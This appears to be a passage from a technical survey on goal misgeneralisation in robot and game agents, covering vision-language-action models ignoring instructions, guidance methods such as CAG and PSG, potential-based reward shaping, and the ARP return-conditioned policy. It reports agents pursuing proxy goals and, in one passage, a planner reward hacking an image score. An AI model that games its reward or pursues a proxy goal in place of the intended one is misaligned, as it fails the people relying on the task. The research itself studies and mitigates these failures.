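An agent can also respond to its instruction without connecting the words to what it sees. One test in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a red object and a blue object, one above the other. The VLAs had learned colour instructions ("red", "blue") in one layout and position instructions ("top", "bottom") in another. The researchers then swapped the layouts, so that only the pairing of instruction and scene was new, while the objects, locations and movements were all familiar. The table shows how often each VLA grasped the right object.

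| VLA | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

A robot choosing at random between the two objects would be right half the time, so 5% is too low to be explained by guessing. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and GR00T-N1.6 apparently still moved down when given the word, even though the red object was now on top. Being-H0.5 instead often took the upper object whatever the instruction. Its 95% for "red" is therefore weak evidence of understanding, since the red object was the upper one.

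Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two kinds of shortcut in six VLAs. They left five LIBERO scenes unchanged and asked for a different object in each. That gave the arm three plausible destinations: where the scene's original target stood, where the requested object had stood in its own training recordings, and where that object stood now. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed.

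The VLAs OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the original target's place in all 100 episodes each, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. These three acted on the scene rather than the instruction. π0 went to where the requested object had been in training in 197 of 200 episodes, π0-FAST in 191 and π0.5 in 157. These models used the instruction, but mostly to select a location learned in training. Even π0.5 closed its gripper on the requested object in only 2 of 200 episodes.

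In the LIBERO suite that Zhang and colleagues used, every requested object was in one of only two places during training. An arm that goes to the newly requested object's training place could therefore easily touch the scene's original target. So in some of the trials that Fang and colleagues attribute to the scene, the arm may have been responding to the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped the requested object with another without changing the instruction. Five VLAs almost always went to the object's old position and never reached the object. π0.5 reached it in 42 of 200 episodes, or 29 in a stricter count that excludes episodes where the swap put the object in a position used in training for another task.

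To find out why π0.5 sometimes succeeded, they blocked parts of the network. The instruction can affect the arm's movement by two routes. On the image route, the model's representation of the picture incorporates the object's name, and the part that generates actions uses that representation. On the direct route, the action part reads the text without going through the image. Blocking the image route reduced the stricter count from 29 to 0. Blocking the direct route raised it to 64 and increased the number of successful episodes from 15 to 81.

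So π0.5 did connect the name to the moved object, and this influenced the arm, but the direct route often sent the arm to the object's old place. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Ordinary tests miss the conflict because both routes lead to the same place in these scenes.

### Which of these failures are goal misgeneralisation

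In these experiments, the training signal was broadly correct because the recordings show an expert following the instruction. The failures differ in what the agent did instead and in whether it could have followed the instruction.

The scene-following VLAs fit Langosco and colleagues' definition fairly well. The definition refers to rewards, and these agents learned by imitation, but success at the instructed task is the natural counterpart of reward. OpenVLA-OFT almost never did the instructed task, but it completed another recognisable task in most trials. Shah and colleagues would also ask whether the model could do the instructed task after a little tuning. In the trials that succeeded only after the researchers removed the distracting object, it could do the task without tuning. But average success with the object removed was still only 40%, so many of the remaining failures may reflect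 a lack of skill.

The case for goal misgeneralisation is clearest for π0.5 and the moved object. Blocking one route, with no retraining, turned many failures into successes, so the model already had the skill and was using it to reach the wrong place. With π0, neither block produced any reaches under the stricter count. Its behaviour looks as purposeful as π0.5's, and Langosco and colleagues' definition would cover both. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, π0's failure may be a capability failure, and finding out would require some retraining.

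"Move down on reading red" is harder to classify, because it may be a proxy goal or something closer to what Langosco and colleagues call a device, with no goal behind it. In the same test, π0.5 often stopped early without grasping anything, which is a capability failure. The vision-only model's near-zero score in SimplerEnv can't be classified, because Lian and colleagues do not report what the arm did instead.

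In an older example, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, trained a Minecraft agent to follow short text or video instructions. When shown a video of someone punching a cow, the agent sometimes ran to the nearest animal and punched that instead. They relate this to goal misgeneralisation and call it one of the agent's most common mistakes, though they do not report how often it happened. The agent received each goal as an embedding, and they suspect that these embeddings also allowed it to generalise so broadly. Punching a pig is a reasonable substitute when there is no cow, but if a cow is nearby, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. They noticed that such errors became less common with more training data, but did not measure the relationship.

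### Strengthening the instruction without a reward

If the instruction has some influence on a policy but too little, one option is to amplify that influence. Lifshitz and colleagues did this in STEVE-1, borrowing a technique called classifier-free guidance from image generators. They had built their agent on a model pretrained on 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos, and it often reverted to the habits of that model when given a goal. At each step, they therefore computed the scores for possible actions twice, once with the goal and once without it, and combined them:

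scores = (1 + λ) · with goal − λ · without goal

Guidance boosts actions that the goal makes more likely, but not those the agent would have taken anyway. With guidance, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as without it (λ = 0). Results were best with λ between 5 and 7 and declined at higher values.

Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), from Fang and colleagues, applies the same idea to a robot's movements. One branch predicts a short sequence of movements from the image and the instruction, and the other predicts it from the image alone. CAG then exaggerates the difference:

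movement = without text + ω · (with text − without text)

At ω = 1, this gives the ordinary prediction. In an invented one-dimensional example, the familiar object is at −1 and the instructed one at +1. Without text, the arm would go to −1. The instruction shifts the prediction by only 0.8, to −0.2. With ω = 1.5, the prediction becomes −1 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is on the correct side but well short of the target. With ω = 3, it becomes 1.4, which overshoots. Fang and colleagues found that a larger ω weakened the visual shortcut, but too large a value made the movements inaccurate. They chose 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

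The second branch can be the same VLA with its text removed, which requires no training, or a separate model trained on images alone. The table gives averages over the four suites of LIBERO-CF.

| Policy | Touched instructed object | Completed instructed task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5, CAG without training | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5, CAG with vision-only model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |
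| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, CAG with vision-only model | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |

CAG reduced completions of the original task much more than it increased completions of the instructed task. For π0.5 with the vision-only model, completions of the original task fell by 24.7 points, while completions of the instructed task rose by 8.5. For OpenVLA-OFT, original-task completions fell by 37.6 points and instructed-task completions rose by only 1.7. One would expect this from the formula, because if a policy ignores its text completely, the difference between the two branches is zero and changing ω has no effect.

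In Fang and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, π0.5 received 20 recordings of one task per scene and at most one of each alternative. Over 10 trials per instruction, CAG raised average success by 17.2 points and the rate of choosing the right object or destination by 9.4 points. It made little difference when the robot was asked for the left-hand of three identical cups. The robot went for the familiar middle cup in 8 of 10 trials without CAG and in 7 with it. Running two branches increased the time to predict each batch of movements from 80 milliseconds to about 130, and using a separate vision-only model nearly doubled the memory required.

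Zhang and colleagues tested the training-free version of CAG. On three of the four LIBERO-CF suites, it raised the success of π0.5 from 12.3% to 17.9%, which confirms that it helps with new instructions. But on the original LIBERO tasks, success fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. When they moved the objects, CAG made little difference on average (the arm reached the target in 61.1% of episodes, against 62.6% without it), but it made some cases much worse. For a moved can of soup, the number of episodes in which the arm reached the can fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. In most episodes the arm closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup used to be, because CAG amplifies every effect of the instruction, including its pull towards the object's old position.

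Their alternative, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), adjusts the two routes separately. π0.5 generates movements by starting from random numbers and correcting them over several steps. At each step, PSG computes the correction three times: once normally, once with the image route blocked, and once with the direct route blocked. It compares the results to find the effect of each route, then adds five times the effect of the image route and subtracts the effect of the direct route. On the suite where π0.5 performed worst with moved objects, the share of episodes in which it reached the target rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, to 95.2%.

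PSG depends on the model finding the named object. It did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name π0.5 hardly connected to the right part of the image. Some of the starting positions used to choose the two multipliers were later reused for evaluation, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

LangForce, the method from Lian and colleagues, intervenes during training instead. It trains a vision-only branch alongside one that also receives the instruction, and aims to maximise log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v), which is how much the instruction raises the log-probability of the expert's action. If the scene alone makes the action 50% likely and the instruction makes it certain, the gain is 1 bit. Only the branch with language runs after training, so the method doesn't slow the robot down. The success rate in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, and a real robot's success rate at picking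 up vegetables rose from 59.2% to 80.8%.

The earlier bound also applies to this objective. If the scene fully determines the instruction, the average gain in the training data cannot exceed zero, however the model is trained. LangForce's improvements must therefore come from scenes that don't fully determine the instruction, or from side effects such as better preservation of the pretrained model's language abilities, which Lian and colleagues also observed. The vegetable experiment is consistent with this explanation, since they recorded all four vegetables in the same scene.

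They therefore call ambiguous training scenes the more fundamental solution. Fang and colleagues' experiments with extra recordings suggest that even a few may help considerably. With no recordings of the left-hand cup, π0.5 never picked it up in 10 trials, with or without CAG. With two recordings, it succeeded in 4 of 10 trials without CAG and 8 of 10 with it.

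## What a per-step reward can and cannot tell an agent

Guidance and extra recordings strengthen an instruction without using a reward. The remedy from Kim and colleagues relies on a reward at every step, and it is natural to assume that a dense reward tells an agent more than a sparse one. Whether it does depends on four properties, which the phrase "dense reward" runs together:

- how often the reward comes
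- whether it depends on the instruction
- whether it distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy goal
- whether the agent receives it after training

The table compares four possible rewards for CoinRun, where the proxy goal is to reach the far wall.

| Reward | How often | Depends on the instruction | Distinguishes coin from wall | Agent receives it after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for reaching the coin | Once | No | Yes, if the coin is elsewhere | No |
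| 1 for each step to the right | Nearly every step | No | No | No |
| Reduction in distance to the coin | Every step | No | Yes, if the coin is elsewhere | No |
| Instruction score, as an input to the policy | Every step | Yes | Yes, if the coin is elsewhere and the score is accurate | Yes |

A reward given at every step may carry no information about the agent's last action. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent rotates a crystal into a target orientation. Under the paper's sparse scheme, the agent gets −1 at every step and +100 at the target. The −1 is the same whichever way the agent turns the crystal, so the agent cannot use it to work out which way is better. The scheme still counts as sparse under the definition in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* because −1 is its base reward.

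An agent can learn poorly even from a reward that varies from state to state. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares two rewards that give every state its own value. An agent learned much less well from the one with an action gap near zero, meaning the best action was worth hardly more than the next best.

Whether a reward distinguishes two goals also depends on the level. In the CoinRun training levels, getting closer to the coin always meant getting closer to the wall.

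### Potential-based shaping

Designers often make a sparse reward denser by adding a second reward that guides the agent towards the first. This is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such an addition leaves the best policy unchanged. Their method assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward:

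F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 5, with a coin in cell 5. Let the potential be minus the distance to the coin, and set the discount factor γ to 1. Each step towards the coin then gives a reward of +1, and each step away gives −1. An agent that goes straight from cell 2 to the coin earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If it first steps back to cell 1, it earns −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, which is also 3.

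The same thing happens in general. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The term for the final state is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode. In an episode that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

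Other additions don't have this guarantee. If the corridor gave +1 for a step towards the coin but no penalty for a step away, the detour through cell 1 would earn 4 instead of 3, and an agent could collect reward forever by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that lack the potential-based form. They also prove that any other addition can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

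### What shaping leaves undecided

In the corridor with the coin in cell 5, "fetch the coin" and "go to the right end" have the same best policy, so they tie under the original reward for the coin. They still tie after shaping, because shaping preserves the ranking. The extra reward can speed up learning, but it cannot by itself distinguish between goals that share their best behaviour in training. No reward can distinguish between two policies that act identically throughout training.

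Several learning algorithms keep Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent receiving potential-based shaping makes exactly the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential built into its Q-values. The shaping reward therefore has the same effect as starting the agent with the designer's guess about which states are promising.

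The benefit of faster early learning varies. The crystal-turning agent learned faster with a dense reward based on the direction and size of its movements, but the agent with the sparse reward caught up by the end of training. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping. Its main advantage was that it was less sensitive to the size of the rewards, which made it easier to tune.

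Inferring a reward from behaviour is similarly ambiguous, because rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping lead to the same optimal behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites two studies that reduced this ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks, which provided information from a wider range of situations.

### Density can still affect what a network learns

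The proof concerns which policies are best, but training produces one particular network, which may not be the best and which depends on the experience it collected. A dense reward changes that experience, so it could still lead the network to one of several equally good policies, even though it doesn't make any of them better than the others.

Experiments by Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, support the first half of this reply. They trained agents to reach a goal under four reward schedules: sparse throughout, dense throughout, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse. The dense reward added potential-based shaping for getting closer to the goal, so that all four schedules would have the same best policies. The table shows some of the average scores. Higher is better, and scales differ between tasks. For the schedules with a switch, the table gives the best result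 from three switching times, which somewhat favours them.

| Task | Sparse | Dense | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a target | 0.0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0.0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 168.9 | 142.4 |
| Cross-shaped maze, one of three goals | 57.8 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 57.3 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

In the robot arm task, the agent learned nothing from the sparse reward, but in the landing task it did as well with the sparse reward as with the dense one. Switching from sparse to dense gave the best score in all four tasks, though the timing mattered. In the landing task, one of the three switching times gave an average score of only 63.4, with a standard deviation of 160.6.

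Park and colleagues attributed the advantage to exploration. In the playroom maze, agents that started with a sparse reward took varied routes, while those with a dense reward throughout took more direct ones. *Exploring Exploration* (2020) predicted a drawback of this kind for both children and artificial agents. Its hypothesis was that a trail of local rewards would help an agent find a goal again in the same place, but slow it down once something blocked the route it had learned.

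So the density of a reward can change what a network learns even when the best policies stay the same. But none of these tasks had a proxy goal alongside the intended one. An agent that scored badly may have been unable to find its way, and the results don't show that a dense reward would make a network more likely to learn the intended goal.

A per-step reward might help where an agent learns the proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is denser, as Langosco and colleagues suspect happened in Keys and Chests. Rewarding every step towards a chest might have made that less likely. In CoinRun, though, the same approach could backfire. When the coin is always at the far right, a reward for getting closer to it also rewards nearly every step to the right, which is the habit the designer wants to avoid.

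### The corridor with the coin moved

A designer could reward each step in the corridor for reducing the distance to the coin or for reducing the distance to the right end. During training, the coin is in cell 5, so both of these dense rewards give +1 for any step right and −1 for any step left, from every cell. They are identical on every path the agent could take, so no amount of exploration in this corridor would reveal which one the designer had chosen.

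At test time, the agent starts in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 1.

| Step | Reward for approaching the coin | Reward for approaching the right end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 → 4 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 → 5 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 → 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 → 1 | +1 | −1 |

The two rewards now differ at every step, so the designer's choice between them matters. But suppose training produced the policy "always go right" and the designer then froze its parameters. Like the CoinRun agents, this agent receives only images, not rewards, so it goes from 3 to 4 to 5 even though each step earns −1. A denser reward during training would not have prevented this, because "always go right" already earned the highest possible reward at every step.

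Resuming training would help, because the algorithm would adjust the policy to avoid the penalties. Another option is to make the latest reward an input to the policy. The agent could then learn to start by going right and to turn round after a negative reward. At test time, it would step from 3 to 4, receive −1, turn round and reach the coin in three more steps.

However, this rule also earns the same reward as "always go right" in training. An agent that always goes right in the training corridor never receives a negative reward, so the part of the rule about turning round never applies. Even if an agent steps left by mistake early in training and gets −1, both policies then step right. An agent that is given the reward can therefore learn the better rule, but it may not.

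### An agent that could observe its penalties

Shah and colleagues found a real agent in this position. It came from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022), a project to build agents that learn by watching others. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world of hills and obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order. The order changes from episode to episode, and the agent isn't told what it is.

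The agent gets a reward of +1 for entering its first sphere. After that, it gets +1 for entering the correct next sphere, −1 for entering a wrong one, and 0 for going back into the sphere it has just left. It also observes its past reward. The reward comes several times per episode, though not at every step, and depends only on the spheres the agent itself visits.

In training, the world often contained a partner that knew the correct order. The partner disappeared at random moments, so the agent learned to follow it, remember the route and carry on alone. After training, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 episodes with each type of partner in worlds with five spheres.

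The agent followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere while the penalties accumulated. Under the game's rules, following it through ten spheres earns +1 and then nine penalties, for a total of −8, while standing still or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1. The agent still got round obstacles skilfully, so this was not a general breakdown. By contrast, when the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, a later paper on the same agent, reports an episode in which it kept to the wrong route after the misleading partner had gone.

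The agent could have done better using the reward it observed. The game accepts the order in either direction, so each of the five spheres has two correct neighbours among the other four. An agent that ignored its partner and picked its second sphere at random would be right half the time, and each result would narrow down the order.

### What its training lacked

The agent had been penalised before, but hardly ever for following its partner. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* notes that the agent had encountered only near-perfect experts. "Follow the partner" and "follow the partner unless this brings penalties" therefore produced almost the same behaviour throughout training. As in the corridor, the agent could receive the reward without any reason to learn what to do when the reward turned negative.

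The original experiments show that an agent can learn to use this reward when training calls for it. The team measured how much an agent relied on its partner with a cultural transmission (CT) score:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. The three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present for the full episode, absent throughout, and present for only the first half. An agent that can only follow the expert scores about 0.75, because it earns E when the expert stays, nothing when the expert is absent, and half of E when the expert leaves halfway. An agent that also remembers the route scores about 1. An agent that does equally well without the expert scores about 0.

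In a small, flat world with four spheres, the CT score rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, then to nearly 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's reward continued to rise, because the agent had started to try different orders of visiting the spheres on its own and keep the one that was rewarded.

In another run, an automatic curriculum made the world larger whenever the CT score exceeded 0.8. The CT score then stayed above 0.7, and the agent never learned to experiment. The reward rule was the same in both runs, so the difference came from the training situations. Presumably, copying remained the easier strategy as trial and error became harder. Shah and colleagues tested an agent trained with a broader version of this curriculum, which also varied the terrain, the obstacles and the partner's speed and disappearances.

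This result may not count as goal misgeneralisation, because Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal. In an example episode with no partner, the agent failed to solve the task, so it may have lacked the skill to find the order by itself. But it didn't need that skill to avoid most of the penalties, since it only had to stop following its partner. Its behaviour is better evidence that it had learned to follow its partner whatever the reward than that it could have completed the task and did something else.

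*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* proposes fixing this by training with a variety of partners, including unreliable ones and ones with different objectives. The content and frequency of the reward would stay the same, but following a partner would sometimes be a mistake, and the agent could learn from the reward when it was. A policy that receives an instruction score likewise has to have learned how to act on it, from situations in which the score made a difference.

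### Direct comparisons of sparse and dense rewards

Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train agents on sparse and dense versions of the same reward, in an environment known to produce goal misgeneralisation, and compare the goals they learn.

Comparing environments gives only a partial answer. The coin and maze experiments used sparse rewards, but sparsity did not always make learning much harder. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes, an agent got +10 for reaching the goal object and nothing otherwise. Even an agent moving at random usually reached an object before the episode timed out, so rewards can't have been very hard to get. The trained agents still ended up with different proxies.

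Frequent, correct rewards haven't prevented goal misgeneralisation either. The tree-chopping agent from Shah and colleagues earned +1 for every tree, then destroyed almost the whole forest. The sphere-visiting agent also had frequent feedback and still misgeneralised. These games differ from CoinRun in almost every other way too, so they can't show whether denser rewards make the problem more or less likely.

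Some proposed remedies change both the density and the content of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) first trains an agent in mazes where the cheese is always in or near the upper right corner. A reward model is then trained on a language model's preferences between examples of behaviour, and the agent resumes training on a combination of this new reward and the original reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The reward model can give a reward at steps where the original reward is zero, but it also adds information about which behaviour the language model prefers. If such an agent did better with the cheese elsewhere, the improvement could come from the denser reward or from this added information.

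Another approach adds information about the goal without making the reward denser. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trains on the usual levels and then continues to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere, where it receives no reward. Its algorithm produces two hypotheses about the true reward that fit the training levels equally well. A person makes a single choice between them and can identify the right one from an image. The agent then trains on that estimate for 100,000 steps, and the paper classes the result as correct goal generalisation.

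A clean test of density would need four groups of CoinRun agents. Two would train with the coin always at the wall, one with only the reward of 10 and the other with potential-based shaping added. The other two would train with the same two rewards but with the coin in varied places. Once all four groups had reached the same level of skill, researchers would move the coin and record whether each agent reached it or ran on to the wall. If shaping made agents reach the coin more often, even when they had only seen it at the wall in training, density would be influencing which goal a network learns. The proof for potential-based shaping doesn't rule out this result, but gives no reason to expect it.

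## A policy guided by a score of each step against the instruction

Kim and colleagues presented the Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy (ARP) at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. They concluded that ARP mitigates goal misgeneralisation because its reward changes at every step with what the agent sees.

ARP is a form of imitation learning, so it does not train its policy to earn more reward. It labels the expert's recordings with rewards before training, and the policy takes rewards as input both during training and afterwards.

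This makes ARP less likely to exploit errors in the reward. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, built a similar image-based score, called VIP, and gave it to a planner that searched for robot movements with high rewards. With more computation, the planner's success rate rose from about 30% to about 45%. When the scores came from other image encoders, more computation made the results worse. Ma and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, where the planner finds movements that score well without achieving the goal. Because ARP doesn't search for high scores, it also can't discover a better response to the score than the one it learned from the recordings.

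### From recordings to a trained policy

The code that Kim and colleagues released divides the method into five steps:

1. Record an expert in the training levels.
2. Adapt CLIP to the game using these recordings (this step is optional).
3. Score every recorded image against the instruction, and compute the returns.
4. Train a policy to predict the expert's action from the images and the return.
5. Put the policy in a new level with a target return, and lower the target as scores come in.

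The instruction score of an image o_t against an instruction x is the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings:

r(o_t, x) = cos(f_vis(o_t), f_txt(x))

Here f_vis is the image encoder and f_txt is the text encoder. The return R_t is the plain sum of the scores from step t to the end of the recording. For example, a recording of three images with invented scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has returns of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues divided all returns by 1,000 to stabilise training.

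The policy then learns by behaviour cloning with the return as an extra input. It minimises this loss over the recordings:

L = Σ ℓ(π(a_t | o_≤t, R_t), a*_t)

Here a*_t is the expert's action and o_≤t is the images up to step t. In the games, the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, so ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the policy gives the expert's action a low probability. For a robot arm, ℓ is the squared difference between the predicted and actual movement.

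The instruction x affects the agent only through the score R_t, a single number at each step, and is not an input to the policy. If a user replaces "coin" with "blue gem", the policy receives the same images but different scores. The policy therefore cannot distinguish between two instructions that produce the same scores.

An ARP policy takes no text as input, but it could ignore the return for the same reason that other policies ignore a fixed instruction, because the images alone may be enough to predict what the expert did. The problem is less severe here because R_t depends on the rest of the recording, including its length, and the current image may not show this.

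To make the policy more sensitive to the return, Kim and colleagues also trained it to predict the return:

L = Σ [CE(â_t, a*_t) + λ · (R̂_t − R_t)²]

CE is the cross-entropy, and â_t and R̂_t are the network's predictions. The network receives its inputs in the order image, return, action, so it predicts R_t from the latest image and earlier steps, before it receives the true value. The weight λ was 0.01 in CoinRun and 0.001 in the mazes. To predict returns well, the network has to represent whatever changes the scores, such as a coin coming into view. The loss does not require the network to use that information when choosing an action, but in CoinRun the loss did make the agent's success depend more on the quality of the scores.

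### The transformer and world-model versions

For the games, Kim and colleagues used ARP-DT, a version built on the Decision Transformer. This small two-layer network bases each action on the last four steps. A separate pretrained encoder, M3AE, processes its images. CLIP supplies only the score, so the policy and the score rely on different networks to recognise the coin.

The target falls by the latest score at each step, so subtracting each target from the previous one gives that score. Because the inputs cover four steps, the network could use these differences to detect whether recent scores have been rising. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) describes the falling returns in a Decision Transformer as a measure of the distance left to the target state.

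It is unclear how much the earlier returns help. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest return affects the prediction of the action, and found that feeding in the whole series can make a Decision Transformer perform worse. This may not hold for ARP when the instruction changes. The images don't show the new instruction, so the earlier scores are the policy's only evidence of which objects now score highly.

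The second version, ARP-RSSM, controls a simulated robot arm. RSSM stands for recurrent state-space model, a type of world model, which is a network that keeps a running summary of the situation and predicts how it will change. At each step, an encoder computes a new summary s_t from the previous summary, the previous action, the current image and R_t. The policy chooses its action from s_t. The loss has four terms:

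L = Σ [−ln p(z_t | s_t) − ln p(R_t | s_t) − ln p(a*_t | s_t) + w · KL]

The first three terms train the summary to retain the image's content (z_t), the return and the expert's action. As in ARP-DT, predicting the return makes the network less likely to discard it. The KL term, with weight w, measures the gap between the encoder's summary and one predicted from the previous summary and action alone. Reducing this gap trains the model to predict how actions change the situation.

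Kim and colleagues trained this version on 100 scripted demonstrations of one task from the RLBench benchmark, with the instruction "grasp the red cup and lift it off the surface with the robotic arm."

### Adapting CLIP to the recordings

The basic versions of ARP use CLIP as it is. For ARP-DT+ and ARP-RSSM+, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the expert recordings. They added two small layers to the end of each of its encoders and blended the output of these layers with CLIP's original output. They trained only the added layers, which limits overfitting and takes little compute, about an hour and a half on one graphics processor for CoinRun.

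Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LIV* that CLIP's own training method matches only the last image of a video to the text. This is a drawback when fine-tuning CLIP to score each step, because the score has to be informative about the earlier images. Kim and colleagues instead combined two losses, one to make the score rise smoothly and one to make it less sensitive to the background.

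The first loss comes from VIP. VIP learns from videos of people doing things, with no record of their movements, and scores how close each image is to a goal image. Ideally, the score is 0 at the goal, −1 one step earlier, a little above −2 one step before that, and so on. Kim and colleagues replaced the goal image with the instruction:

L_VIP = (1 − γ) · E[−r(o₁, x)] + log E[exp(r(o_t, x) + 1 − γ · r(o_t₊₁, x))]

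E is the average over the recordings. The first term falls when the first image scores higher, which links the beginning of the task to its goal. The second falls when each image scores lower than the one after it. For example, if γ is 0.98 and an image scores 0.2, the exponential is about 2.5 (e^0.906) when the next image scores 0.3 and about 3.0 (e^1.102) when it scores 0.1. Training therefore favours scores that increase as the expert proceeds. The two terms balance when r(o_t, x) is about −1 + γ · r(o_t₊₁, x), so the score indicates how many steps remain.

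Kim and colleagues print the first term without its minus sign. As printed, the term would push the first image away from the instruction, the opposite of its stated purpose. The formula above uses the sign from *LIV*, which has the same loss with a text goal, so the omission is presumably a misprint. γ must also be below 1 here, because otherwise the first term would disappear, although they use γ = 1 when adding up returns.

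A cosine similarity can't count steps exactly because it lies between −1 and 1, so it can't rise by about 1 per step for more than two steps. *LIV* deals with this by dividing the cosine by 1 − γ, which gives a range of −50 to 50 when γ is 0.98. ARP's score is defined as the plain cosine, so it is safer to read it as a number that tends to rise with progress than as a count of the remaining steps.

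The second loss trains an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from its effects. It receives the embeddings of two consecutive images and the instruction, and a prediction layer g has to identify what the expert did between them:

L_IDM = E[ℓ(g(f_vis(o_t), f_vis(o_t₊₁), f_txt(x)), a*_t)]

To recognise a jump, the image encoder has to capture the player's upward movement, and the colour of the sky doesn't help with that. L_IDM should therefore make the embeddings depend less on textures and backgrounds, which change from level to level. The total loss is L_VIP + β · L_IDM, with β set to 1.5 in CoinRun and 2 in the mazes.

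Neither loss distinguishes the coin from the wall, because the CoinRun recordings all come from levels with the coin at the far right. In those levels, a score for closeness to the wall rises as steadily as one for closeness to the coin, and both would be equally compatible with predicting the expert's actions. Fine-tuning could therefore give the score the same ambiguity it is supposed to resolve. CLIP's earlier training on images and text favours the coin, and keeping the original encoders frozen helps preserve the effect of that training. Kim and colleagues show an example in which the fine-tuned score rises as the agent approaches a coin in the middle of a test level.

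### Steering the agent in a new level

Nobody knows the return for a new level in advance, so the policy needs a target. For the games, Kim and colleagues used the 90% quantile of the returns in the recordings, the value that 90% of those returns fell below. For the robot arm, they used the median. As in the Decision Transformer, the system then subtracts each score from the target.

During training, the return R_t is the sum of the scores that actually followed in the recording. In a new level, it is instead the initial target minus the scores so far, so it reflects the agent's past. The method works only if this value is a good enough substitute for the sum of the scores that will follow.

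The table continues the invented example. The target of 0.9 comes from the recording that scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. One agent moves towards the coin and the other away from it.

| Step | Towards: target | Towards: score of image | Away: target | Away: score of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| After step 3 | 0.0 | | 0.5 | |

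At step 2, the agents see different images but have the same target, because the system has subtracted only the score of the first image. The first move doesn't affect the target until step 3. The agent that moved towards the coin then has 0.4 left, as in the recording. The other has 0.6 left, which is between the recording's returns at steps 2 and 3.

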